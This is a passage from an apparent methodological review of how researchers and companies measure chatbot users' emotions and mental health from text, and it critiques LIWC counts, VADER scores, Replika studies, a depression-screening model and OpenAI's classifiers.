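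A user who switches from typing to talking could seem more self-focused and less unhappy on the same day, because conversation tends to contain more *I* words and fewer negative emotion words than tweets or blogs. Speech also contains more fillers such as *like* and *well*, which older LIWC lists counted as positive. A company can score voice and typed messages separately if its app records which is which, but not if the user dictates through the phone's keyboard, because the app then receives ordinary text.

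### Role-play and fiction

If a user types "Mara wept at her brother's grave" for a story, the sadness is Mara's, and the user may be happy. Scenes like this raise negative emotion scores, and love scenes raise positive ones.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34 percent of 573,453 English WildChat conversations involved requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Counting only one conversation per user lowered the share to 7.1 percent, because 2 percent of the fiction users accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction. This is another reason to average each user's messages first.

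Keywords are a poor way to filter out fiction. A search for *story*, *dialogue*, *script* and *scene* matched 35 percent of conversations. The researchers' language-model classifier flagged nearly the same share, but only about half of the conversations were the same. The search picked up requests for computer scripts and would miss "What if Arya was a Lady?", a question about a character in *Game of Thrones*.

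The classifier did much better on 300 conversations that Gupta and colleagues labeled by hand. It identified 94 percent of the fiction, and 97 percent of the conversations it flagged as fiction were fiction. At those rates, about 3 percent of the conversations left after filtering would be fiction.

Even a filter that removed all role-play and nothing else could discard real distress. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes a user who approaches painful experiences through fictional scenarios because "the distance makes them easier to process". The character's suffering may be the best evidence of this user's own. Filtering might also leave very little text from an app built around role-play. Researchers who study such apps should probably report scores both with and without role-play, since neither is clearly right.

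### Other people's troubles and readier disclosure

"My sister is depressed and cries every night. How can I help?" raises the user's sadness score, although it describes the sister's sadness. Filtering by topic doesn't solve this. In a 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic used a classifier to select conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and excluded general questions. Such a filter would remove "What are the symptoms of depression?" but presumably keep the question about the sister.

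A language model could instead label whose feelings a message describes. But discarding every message about someone else could remove evidence of how users themselves feel, because people who care for a sick relative often describe the relative's decline and their own exhaustion in the same message.

People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a friend, since they needn't fear gossip or judgment. This would make chatbot users look unhappier than people who post on social media, even if both groups felt the same. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's disclosures to a chatbot became more personal over repeated sessions. A new user's negative-emotion score could therefore rise for weeks because she is starting to trust the app, even if her mood isn't getting worse.

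The effect on scores could be large. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which combined surveys of Character.AI users with donated chats, found emotional distress in 60.8 percent of the conversations with high self-disclosure and suicidal thoughts in 18.0 percent.

Filtering out disclosure makes no sense, because researchers hope to find it. Disclosure may even make word counts more accurate, since emotion words tracked feelings best in studies where people were describing their feelings. But a company should compare users who have been on the app for a similar length of time, or it may mistakenly conclude that its longest-term users are its unhappiest.

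### The model's own words

A researcher who scores a whole conversation also counts the chatbot's replies, which are often longer than the user's messages. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, show how different chatbot and human text can be. They had three language models reply, in the style of a fellow caregiver, to posts from two online communities for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. They used LIWC2015 to compare these replies with community members' replies.

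| LIWC2015 category (% of words) | Human replies | AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Sadness | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Negative emotion | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Positive emotion | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| *I*, *me*, *my* | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| *You*, *your* | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The models used four times as many anxiety words as people in the communities, probably because they kept naming the caregiver's feelings, as in "It sounds like you're feeling really worried and unsure what to do next." People in the communities talked more often about their own experience with a parent or spouse, which explains their higher rate of *I*.

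Suppose a user types 100 words, of which 0.4 percent are anxiety words, and the chatbot replies with 400 words at 1.7 percent. The conversation then contains an expected 0.4 anxiety words from the user and 6.8 from the chatbot, so the pooled score is

(0.4 + 6.8) / 500 = 1.44%

This is 3.6 times the user's own rate, and the chatbot supplied 94 percent of the matches. The pooled score also responds more to changes in the chatbot than to changes in the user:

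| What changes | Calculation | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.4 + 6.8) / 500 | 1.44% |
| The user's rate doubles to 0.8% | (0.8 + 6.8) / 500 | 1.52% |
| The chatbot's replies become twice as long | (0.4 + 13.6) / 900 | 1.56% |
| A new model uses anxiety words at a rate of 1.0% | (0.4 + 4.0) / 500 | 0.88% |

If a company pooled users' messages with the chatbot's replies, replacing its model could make its users appear 39 percent less anxious. At the rates in the caregiver study, pooling would make the user appear more anxious than her messages alone would, but less self-focused, because her score for *I* would fall from 4.2 to 1.56 percent.

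These rates are an example and may not hold for other chatbots. The 0.4 percent comes from people who were giving support, and people asking for it may use more anxiety words. Goel and colleagues also used small models and told them to sound like peers. In *The Cognitive–Affective Tradeoff In Human–AI Dialogue*, Deng and Tang (2026) used LIWC to analyze 5,000 journaling conversations and found that the human text was more emotionally expressive and the AI text more analytic. Pooling the human and AI text might lower the emotion scores of those conversations.

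Researchers can usually remove the chatbot's replies, because most logs label each turn as the user's or the chatbot's. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), for example, used donated ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people, with every turn labelled this way. But a user may paste a reply back into the chat and ask for a friendlier version, and the log then labels the chatbot's words as the user's.

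*Authorship Drift* (2026) measured how much of a model's text ended up in people's essays by looking for three-word sequences that appeared in both, after excluding anything the person had written first. The same check would find chatbot replies copied into user messages, but it would miss close paraphrases, and common phrases such as "I feel like" would produce some false matches.

### Emotional mirroring in companion chats

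Companion chatbots adjust their emotional tone to the user's. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations that users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI had posted on Reddit as screenshots. A vision-language model turned the screenshots into text with about 90 percent accuracy.

The researchers used a RoBERTa neural network, rather than word counts, to give each turn a score between 0 and 1 for each emotion. The network was trained on Reddit comments with emotion labels. They kept eight emotions and estimated how much the chatbot's score in each reply rose with the user's score in the turn before. In the paper's text, the slopes range from 0.089 for fear to 0.333 for joy, but its results table also lists a slope of 0.068 for surprise. The slope for sadness was 0.166, so if a user's sadness score rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the reply's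 score would rise by about 0.08.

The emotions in the chatbots' replies therefore only partly matched those of their users. On average, the replies also expressed more joy and optimism, and less anger and disgust, than the users' messages. Including the replies in the analysis would make an angry user look calmer.

Because chatbots mirror their users, the replies contain some information about the user. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's wording also differed for users with more depressive symptoms. This is a reason to analyze the replies separately rather than add them to the user's score.

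The slopes may not apply to ordinary conversations, because people post screenshots that are funny, touching or shocking, and the screenshots here averaged only about five turns. A slope also can't show that the chatbot was copying the user, since two characters in the same sad scene will both sound sad.

### How replies change what users write

The chatbot can also influence the user. In the Reddit screenshots, users were the first to strongly express seven of the eight emotions, but Chu and colleagues note that longer conversations might be more reciprocal.

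In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured this influence in WildChat with LIWC's function-word categories, such as pronouns and negations. The measure is the chance that a message contains a word from a category when the message before it did, minus the usual chance. It averaged 0.035 for users replying to ChatGPT, within the range of 0.020 to 0.036 found in conversations between people, and 0.068 for ChatGPT replying to users.

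Users' figure for personal pronouns was 0.048, which means that a user who normally includes one in 60 percent of messages would include one in about 65 percent of messages that follow a reply containing one. The effect is small, and a shared topic could account for some of it, but the usual difference in pronoun use between people with and without depressive symptoms is also small.

Other studies differ on how much users adapt to the chatbot. Blevins found no consistent change during a conversation, but cites a study of 1,319 GPT-4o conversations in which users' pronoun use moved steadily closer to the model's. In *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, users and chatbots often converged in meaning while diverging in style, and the chatbot did most of the adapting. In *Human Alignment*, people playing a cooperative word game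 used more self-referential language when they interacted with a language model, which could affect scores for *I*.

A chatbot's questions probably affect a user's scores more than its style does. A user whose companion app asks, "Are you still anxious about tomorrow?" may reply, "Yes, really anxious", and score 33 percent on anxiety. In the same mood, she may answer a question about dinner with "Pasta again" and score zero. The chatbot can also draw out feelings by talking about itself. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot's self-disclosure led people to disclose more about sensitive topics.

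A chatbot's replies also depend on what the user said earlier. Kwok and colleagues had simulated users make equally personal disclosures after different conversations, and found that language models' replies could differ, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. Most of the differences they detected after a deep disclosure were still detectable after four turns of shallower talk. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore get different replies and go on to write different things.

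Deleting the chatbot's turns does not remove their influence on the user's words, which are partly answers to them. If a company updates its chatbot to ask about feelings more often, users will probably type more emotion words, and the company could mistake this for a decline in their wellbeing. It can check by giving the update to a random half of users and asking both halves about their mood. It could also score only the first message of each conversation, which the user types before the chatbot has replied, but these messages contain little text and many are task requests.

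## What word counts have shown about chatbot users

One study compared word counts in chatbot logs with answers to the PHQ-8 and found that people with depressive symptoms write to ChatGPT a little differently from other people, but not differently enough to identify which users have symptoms. Researchers who study companion chatbots have often counted words in Reddit posts instead, because the posts are public and chat logs are not.

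### Depressive symptoms in ChatGPT histories

In spring 2026, Sehgal and colleagues recruited 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants donated their ChatGPT histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and completed the PHQ-8. A quarter (195) scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate depressive symptoms. The researchers calculated every measure for each participant before averaging.

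| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 | 0.29 |
| Absolutist words per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.37 |
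| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |

All of these differences are statistically significant and in the direction that earlier research on depression would predict. They remained significant when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, gender and amount of use, although the gap in pronouns shrank from 5.5 to 4.7 words per 1,000. A random participant with symptoms would use more first-person pronouns than one without symptoms about 58 percent of the time, and more absolutist words 56 percent of the time.

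The time of day did at least as well as either word count, and a company can record it without analysing any text. People with symptoms may be awake at night because they can't sleep, or because they work shifts or care for a relative. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) labelled the conversations for the last three measures. The researchers describe its labels as exploratory and did not validate them.

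Participants used absolutist words much less often than people on the internet forums that Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone studied. Even for participants with symptoms, the rate was 0.43 percent, less than half the 0.97 percent on the forums for general topics and physical illnesses. The two studies may have used different word lists, but requests for recipes and computer code probably explain much of the gap. A company that compared its users with the forum averages would conclude that hardly any of them were depressed.

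### *She* and *her* before sadness

Sehgal and colleagues also compared the two groups on LIWC-22 categories. The table shows some of the strongest correlations in the users' own text. A positive number means that people with symptoms used more words in that category.

| LIWC-22 category | Correlation with having symptoms |
|---|---|
| *She*, *he* and similar pronouns | 0.19 |
| References to women and girls | 0.16 |
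| All pronouns | 0.16 |
| Negations | 0.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.12 |
| *I*, *me*, *my* | 0.12 |
| Work | −0.11 |
| Lifestyle | −0.13 |

Sadness is not among the ten categories most typical of people with symptoms. The strongest category is unrelated to emotion and accounts for only about 3.5 percent of the variation between the groups. *Her* was the word in users' messages most closely linked to symptoms.

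The most likely explanation is that people with symptoms asked ChatGPT more often about their relationships and less often about work than people without symptoms. The share of conversations about problems with other people was twice as high in the group with symptoms. Gender may also have contributed, because women made up 58 percent of that group and 43 percent of the other, and women may write more about female friends and relatives. In either case, LIWC mostly measured what people were discussing, so a user who asked for help with a letter to her landlady would score as slightly more depressed.

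The word with the highest correlation in the comparison was *things*, at 0.23, in ChatGPT's replies rather than the users' messages. ChatGPT presumably uses the word more when people ask about their lives than when they ask about spreadsheets.

### The two weeks the PHQ-8 asks about

The PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks, but half of the participants had used ChatGPT in at least 13 different months, so most of the text came from outside those two weeks. To check whether this mattered, Sehgal and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the most recent conversations. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people with and without symptoms. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

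| Period before the survey | Median conversations per person | First-person pronouns | Absolutist words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 105.5 | 0.29* | 0.22* |
| 90 days | 31 | 0.37* | 0.16 |
| 60 days | 21 | 0.31* | 0.13 |
| 30 days | 12 | 0.21* | 0.10 |
| 14 days | 7 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Neither word count differed significantly in the two weeks that the questionnaire covers. A shortage of text explains this better than the possibility that the words reflect a lasting trait rather than recent symptoms. The gap in average pronoun rates shrank only from 5.5 to 4.6 words per 1,000, and the gap in absolutist words grew slightly, from 0.65 to 0.76.

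Pronoun rates were noisier in the two-week data than in the full histories. The published figures imply that their standard deviation rose from about 19 words per 1,000 to about 30, as expected when a typical person contributes seven conversations instead of more than a hundred. The number of participants also fell to 638, because some had not used ChatGPT in those two weeks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the two-week difference in pronouns runs from about −0.03 to 0.33, so the true difference could be zero or as large as in the full histories.

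For pronouns, a 90-day window worked best because shorter windows contained too little text and longer ones included text from the wrong period, but this window did not help with absolutist words. The language model's labels were more robust than the word counts. The shares of conversations about mental health and about problems with other people still differed significantly in the last two weeks.

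Pronoun rates can also change considerably between periods. Among people without symptoms, the average rose from 25.3 per 1,000 words in the full histories to 32.4 in the last two weeks. That rise of 7.1 is larger than the gap of 5.5 between people with and without symptoms. Some of it may be due to participants who drop out of the shorter period, but people may also have begun to use ChatGPT for more personal matters. A company could mistake either change for an increase in depression.

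### Flagging individual users

Sehgal and colleagues then tried to predict from language alone which participants had symptoms. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, and tested it on participants left out of the training data. The best version used the LIWC categories in users' own messages and reached an AUROC of 0.591, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

At its standard threshold, the model had a precision of 0.341, meaning that about 34 of every 100 people it flagged had symptoms. Its recall was 0.487, so it found about 49 of every 100 people with symptoms.

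| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| PHQ-8 below 10 | 184 | 387 | 571 |
| Total | 279 | 487 | 766 |

The model flagged 279 people, 184 of them wrongly, and missed 100 of the 195 it should have flagged. It classified 63 percent of participants correctly. Labeling everyone symptom-free would have been correct for about 75 percent of participants, but would have identified none of the 195.

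A quarter of the participants had symptoms, so flagging people at random would have been right about 25 percent of the time. The model's flags were right 34 percent of the time. That share would fall in a population where symptoms are less common. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's users have symptoms and the model makes errors at the same rates as in the study. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly flag about 244 of the 500 with symptoms and wrongly flag about 3,060 of the other 9,500, so about 7 percent of its flags would be right.

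The model also performs poorly at other thresholds. The next table shows what would happen among the same 10,000 users if the company set the threshold to produce very few false alarms or very few missed cases. The first and last rows assume that the scores in both groups follow bell curves with an AUROC of 0.591.

| Threshold | Users flagged | Flags that are right | Users with symptoms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
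| Strict: wrongly flags 1% of users without symptoms | 106 | 11% | 489 of 500 |
| As published | About 3,300 | 7% | 256 of 500 |
| Lenient: finds 90% of users with symptoms | About 8,300 | 5% | 50 of 500 |

The strict version would find 11 people out of 500. The lenient version would flag most of the service's users, and its flags would be right only slightly more often than random ones.

How much these errors matter depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only invites flagged users to fill in a short questionnaire, a false alarm takes a few seconds of their time. Even then, the model adds little, because asking the 3,300 flagged users would reach 244 people with symptoms, while asking 3,300 users at random would reach 165. Asking everyone would reach more of them without analysing anyone's private conversations. If a flag instead restricts an account or notifies a parent, more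 than nine in ten of the users affected would not have the symptoms that supposedly justified it.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening or for deciding who needs help first, and that it can't justify screening private histories without users' knowledge. That seems right, and the study may even overstate how well the method would work in practice. Its participants had agreed to donate their histories and had used ChatGPT for at least a month, and a typical participant contributed more than a hundred conversations, whereas a company would also have to score people who had only just signed up.

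### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether people change after they start using Replika, a companion app. They studied what users posted on Reddit about their lives, hobbies and other interests, without access to any conversations with Replika. This avoids problems such as role-play and the chatbot's replies appearing in the log, but it can't show whether the words people type to a companion reflect their wellbeing.

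The researchers searched the main Replika forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep", and found 3,451. They then collected everything these people posted anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum. The current version of the paper compares them with three groups: people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who used voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

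To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched Replika users with people who had posted about as often and used similar language beforehand. They also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If the share of lonely posts rose by 3 percentage points among Replika users and by 2 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect of Replika would be 1 point.

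One of the emotional measures was the share of words in LIWC's affect category. To measure loneliness, depression, anxiety and suicidal ideation, the researchers used classifiers trained on posts from forums such as r/lonely, r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. They trained some of the classifiers themselves and took the rest from other researchers. These classifiers learn which words and short phrases are typical of such posts. They are more flexible than a fixed lexicon but, like a word count, do not model the meaning of a sentence.

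The table gives results from an earlier version of the paper, which had two comparison groups. The percentages are the estimated effects of using Replika, and the figures in brackets are the same effects in standard deviations.

| Measure | Compared with users of other AI | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional words (LIWC) | 13% (0.12) | 5% (0.02), not significant |
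| Loneliness | 106% (0.19) | 63% (0.14) |
| Suicidal ideation | 28% (0.12) | 38% (0.19) |
| Depression | −5% (−0.04), not significant | 15% (0.18) |
| Anxiety | −20% (−0.18) | 10% (0.09), not significant |

The LIWC result is weak evidence. The affect category includes both pleasant and unpleasant words, so a higher score could mean that people were happier, sadder or both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the result reflects "heightened emotional expressiveness", but Replika users kept using emotional words at the same rate. The result looks like an increase only because the rate fell in the comparison groups.

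The results for loneliness and suicidal ideation are more worrying, though the effects are smaller than the percentages suggest. The 106 percent effect on loneliness equals only 0.19 standard deviations, probably because few posts count as lonely to begin with. As with emotional words, most of the gap comes from a decline in the comparison groups, while loneliness among Replika users rose only slightly. The difference-in-differences estimates appear to be in percentage points. If so, Replika use raised the share of lonely posts by about half a point and the share of posts with suicidal ideation by 0.6 to 0.95 points.

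The results for anxiety and depression depend on the comparison group and the statistical method. Replika users expressed less anxiety than users of other AI, but no less than people who did not post about AI. A matched comparison showed no significant difference in depression between Replika users and users of other AI, but a difference-in-differences estimate for the same groups showed a highly significant relative increase among Replika users.

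The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. In the text of the earlier version, difference-in-differences shows no significant change in words about thinking and perception, but the table marks the difference from people who did not post about AI as highly significant. In the text of the current version, the estimate for emotional words is not significant in the comparison with chatbot users, but the table lists it as 0.27 with three stars, meaning highly significant. These inconsistencies don't affect the main findings on loneliness, but they are another reason not to rely much on the LIWC result.

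### The Replika forums themselves

More seriously, the study apparently counts posts in the Replika forums. The researchers describe collecting each user's entire Reddit history and don't mention leaving those forums out. Because the "before" period ends when a person first posts or comments in a Replika forum, only the "after" period can contain such posts, and it must contain at least one.

People in these forums often explain why they turned to a companion. In one post paraphrased in the paper, someone who has been losing friends asks whether Replika could help with the loneliness. A classifier trained on r/lonely would probably label that post as lonely, even if its author had felt just as lonely the year before without mentioning it on Reddit.

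A small number of such posts could produce the whole effect. Suppose a woman writes 100 Reddit posts a year and 2 of them sound lonely. After she discovers Replika, she writes the same 100 posts plus 10 in Replika forums, one of which sounds lonely. Her share of lonely posts rises from 2 percent to 2.7 percent (3 of 110), although she is no lonelier than before. That 0.7-point increase is larger than either difference-in-differences estimate for loneliness.

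The comparison groups don't remove this problem. People who join a forum about ChatGPT or Alexa are more likely to post about prompts or smart light bulbs than about their lack of friends. Yuan and colleagues could test this explanation by rerunning the analysis without any posts from Replika forums. If the increase in lonely posts remained, it would be much stronger evidence that users' lives had changed.

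The classifiers are reportedly about 90 percent accurate, but they could still show a rise in suicidal ideation when no more people are suicidal. Suppose 1 percent of posts express suicidal ideation, and the classifier is right about 90 percent of posts of both kinds. It would then flag 10.8 percent of all posts, most of them wrongly. If a change of subject raised the share of ordinary posts wrongly flagged from 10 to 11 percent, flagged posts would rise by about one percentage point, which is as large as the biggest effect on suicidal ideation in the study.

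The researchers looked for Replika users in posts from January 2023 onwards. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, which upset many users. Some people may have first posted in a Replika forum because of the removal, in which case their distress afterwards would be a reaction to losing a feature rather than an effect of having a companion.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed Replika and Character.AI users. Some described comfort and growing confidence, while one said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough for her. Interviews with a small number of volunteers can't show how common this is, but they make it plausible that some users withdraw from other people. The researchers accept that their study can't establish causality and warn against applying its measures to individuals.

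### What "grief valence" measures

Yuan and colleagues also report that Replika users showed "greater grief expression". They based this claim on a lexicon of 2,357 words and phrases typical of grief forums. They looked up these words in ANEW and calculated each person's average valence and average activation (how intense the words are).

Valence measures how pleasant words are. If Replika users' grief valence rises, their grief-related words have become more pleasant on average, which is not an obvious sign of more grief. The average also doesn't measure how often people use those words, so a person who uses one grief word in a year can have the same grief valence as someone who writes about a dead parent every day.

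Valence and activation also changed by almost identical amounts: 0.20 and 0.21 among Replika users, 0.04 for both among users of other AI, and 0.16 for both among people who did not post about AI. There is no clear reason why words should become more pleasant and more intense by the same amount. The scores may partly reflect how *many* grief words people used, for example if text without any counted as zero. In that case, "greater grief expression" might be a fair description after all, but the method as described does not measure it. The grief result is best treated as unexplained until someone counts the words directly.

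### When a companion changes or disappears

Some of the same researchers used the same grief lexicon and similar forum-trained classifiers to study events in which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events, including the end of Replika's erotic role-play, OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and Character.AI's decision to bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums about the affected services, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it.

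Grief activation and expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal ideation rose immediately after a disruption. Several measures, including loneliness and suicidal expression, changed more when users lost something that had supported the relationship, such as romantic conversation or the companion itself.

This design has an important advantage over comparing Replika users before and after their first forum post, because the company, not the user, chose the date of each event. The researchers compared the same forums before and after each event, and used forums about movies, mental health and Alexa to allow for unrelated changes in what people wrote on Reddit.

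A forum's average score can change because different people are posting. After an unpopular update, contented users may stay silent while angry ones who had not posted for months return to complain. The subject of the posts changes too. A classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch or r/depression might flag a post that says "they killed her" about a deleted character. The person who wrote it may be in real distress, or may be exaggerating as people do about a cancelled television series.

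The choice of events also made a rise in negative language more likely. Do and colleagues included a disruption only if it cut off access completely or there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The average increase therefore applies to complete losses of access and changes known to have upset users, not to software updates in general. This problem affects the comparisons between different kinds of disruption less, although 19 events are not many for separating the effects of four risk factors.

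### A formula for "relational harm"

In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) used VADER to study what Replika users write when the app goes wrong. They analysed posts and comments from Replika forums between March 2017 and January 1, 2021. They chose this period to study attachment before large language models made companions fluent, so the posts are about a much simpler chatbot than those people use today.

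The researchers started with five terms, such as "glitch" and "not working", and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand them into a list of 321. Most describe software problems, but 86 are "intimacy" terms such as *I love*, *trust* and *best friend*. From these terms and VADER's scores they calculate a "relational harm" score for each post:

relational harm = 0.4 × *I* + 0.3 × *B* + 0.3 × *N*

*I* is the number of intimacy terms divided by the number of words and multiplied by 50, capped at 1. *B* is calculated the same way from terms about software problems. *N* is the proportion of the text that VADER rates as negative, averaged over sentences. A post with no intimacy terms or no problem terms scores zero.

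One intimacy term and one problem term are enough to give any post of up to 50 words a score of 0.7, even if it contains no negative words. This contradicts the paper's claim that a post can score high only if it combines intimacy, software problems and negative sentiment. The three messages below are invented, but every matched term is on the published list.

| Message | *I* | *B* | *N* | Relational harm |
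|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love the new update" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "Connection error again" | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| "It doesn't remember that my daughter died" | 0 | 1 | above 0 | 0 |

The happy user's message in the first row scores high because *new update* is on the list of software problems. The second message scores even higher because *connection* counts as an intimacy term and *connection error* counts as a software problem. The third describes the kind of harm that most concerns Vidler and Middleweek, who report that companions kept asking users about relatives who had died. It scores zero because it contains no intimacy term.

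Long posts are also at a disadvantage. If someone writes 200 words about losing a companion and uses one term of each kind, *I* and *B* are both 0.25. With an *N* of 0.15, the post scores 0.22, less than a third of the score for "I love the new update".

The program also matches terms inside other words. Its search for *erp*, the abbreviation for erotic role-play, would match *interpret*, and its search for *lag* would match *flag*.

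Nothing in the paper validates the score. Vidler and Middleweek chose the weights themselves, acknowledge that they have not compared the word list with human judgments, and report no relational harm scores in their results. They argue that ordinary benchmarks don't apply because there is no "ground truth for human-AI intimacy". Even if there is no ground truth for intimacy, the score could still be checked. Two people could read 200 posts and mark the ones that describe someone hurt by a change to their companion, and the researchers could see whether the marked posts have higher scores. They could also ask the people who wrote the posts whether they were hurt.

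The formula may still be useful for choosing which posts to read first, which is roughly the purpose the paper describes. If it mistakes "Connection error again" for a post about heartbreak, it wastes the reader's time, but the reader can see the mistake. A company that used the same score to decide whether an update had harmed its users, without reading the posts, would not see such mistakes.

### Selecting for love and then finding it

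The study's main findings rest on simpler counts, which are skewed by how posts were selected. Vidler and Middleweek report that 7,032 of their 14,081 posts and comments, about half, contain intimacy language, which they call the dominant feature of the community. But a post could enter the data set because it contained an intimacy term. Those terms appear in roughly 4 percent of the forums' approximately 158,000 posts and comments.

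Only 976 posts both use an intimacy term and mention a software problem. This implies that about 8,000 posts mention a problem and that about 12 percent of those also use an intimacy term. Some people clearly described faults in the language of relationships, but the data do not suggest that half did.

Posts with intimacy terms also had a higher average VADER score (0.20) than posts in the four categories of software problems (0.04 to 0.07). The paper treats this gap as a measurable sign of intimacy. But *love* has a weight of 3.2 in VADER, so "I love her" scores 0.64 on its own. Posts selected because they contain *I love* will therefore score as positive, whatever they are about.

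The same applies to the claim that users express "love and pain simultaneously". On a scale from −1 to 1, posts with both an intimacy term and a software problem averaged 0.080, compared with 0.055 for posts with only a problem. One extra "I love her" in every 25 sentences would account for the difference. An average close to zero also can't show that love and pain occur together, because a post with no emotion would score about the same.

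After a software update in December 2020, many users found that their companion had lost what it had learned about them. The number of posts tripled in the following weeks, and the average VADER sentiment score fell to 0.10. The researchers, who read posts as well as scoring them, describe the reaction as grief. But the average was still positive, so a company that relied on VADER alone might have concluded that its users were fairly content.

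### Studies that asked the users

Questionnaires have produced clearer results about companion users than word counts have. *The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated chats containing a total of 464,687 messages. The study used the chats and users' own descriptions to identify who was using the chatbot for companionship, but it measured wellbeing with survey questions.

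In one survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall, but people who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them heavily. Averaging all heavy users together would have hidden this difference. The survey can't show whether companionship use lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek it out, since people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship.

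*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers attribute to less interaction with other people. The case for an effect is somewhat stronger because the companionship use came first, though people whose social lives were already shrinking might also keep using a companion for longer. The researchers identified companionship by classifying how users described their relationship with the chatbot in writing, but measured loneliness by asking them to respond to the statement "I feel lonely."

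## Language-model classifiers as a replacement, and how to check them

A language-model classifier is a large language model used to answer a question about a message or a whole conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support. It can take account of negation, context and much sarcasm, which word counts mostly miss. But its answers are still based only on the text, and the few studies that have compared such answers with users' own found mixed results.

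### How OpenAI's classifiers work

OpenAI built 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiers, for a joint project with the MIT Media Lab. Each classifier is a prompt, or written instruction, to a language model (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The prompt for "Seeking Support" asks whether the user is actively looking for emotional support or comfort from the assistant. The model receives the message and the earlier part of the conversation, and must answer yes, no or unsure.

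Every prompt also includes an instruction to disregard any story the user wants help with. A scene in which a character weeps at her brother's grave should therefore not count as the user's sadness, a distinction that a word list can't make.

The classifiers form two tiers. Five broad ones check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are narrower, and most of them classify single messages from the user or the assistant. The program runs a narrow classifier only if a related broad one is positive, so a conversation about a spreadsheet usually needs only five classifications. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25. The drawback is that the narrow classifiers don't run on conversations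 the broad ones miss.

A prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of words for a lexicon. The "Distress from Unavailability" classifier is meant to detect signs of dependency, but its listed indicators include frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose. A programmer who types "still broken, I've been at this for three hours" would meet that criterion. The broad tier probably screens out most conversations of this kind. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many, because Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small internal set of examples and give no error rates.

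### Labels compared with questionnaires

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's randomized trial in full. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants also filled in four questionnaires, so the researchers could compare the classifiers' labels with people's own answers.

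| Questionnaire | Average near the start (± spread) | How often the classifiers fired |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 ± 0.77 | More often for lonelier people |
| Socializing with people (0 to 5) | 3.23 ± 0.92 | Less often for more sociable people |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | 1.45 ± 0.73 | No similar pattern |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 1.20 ± 0.35 | No similar pattern |

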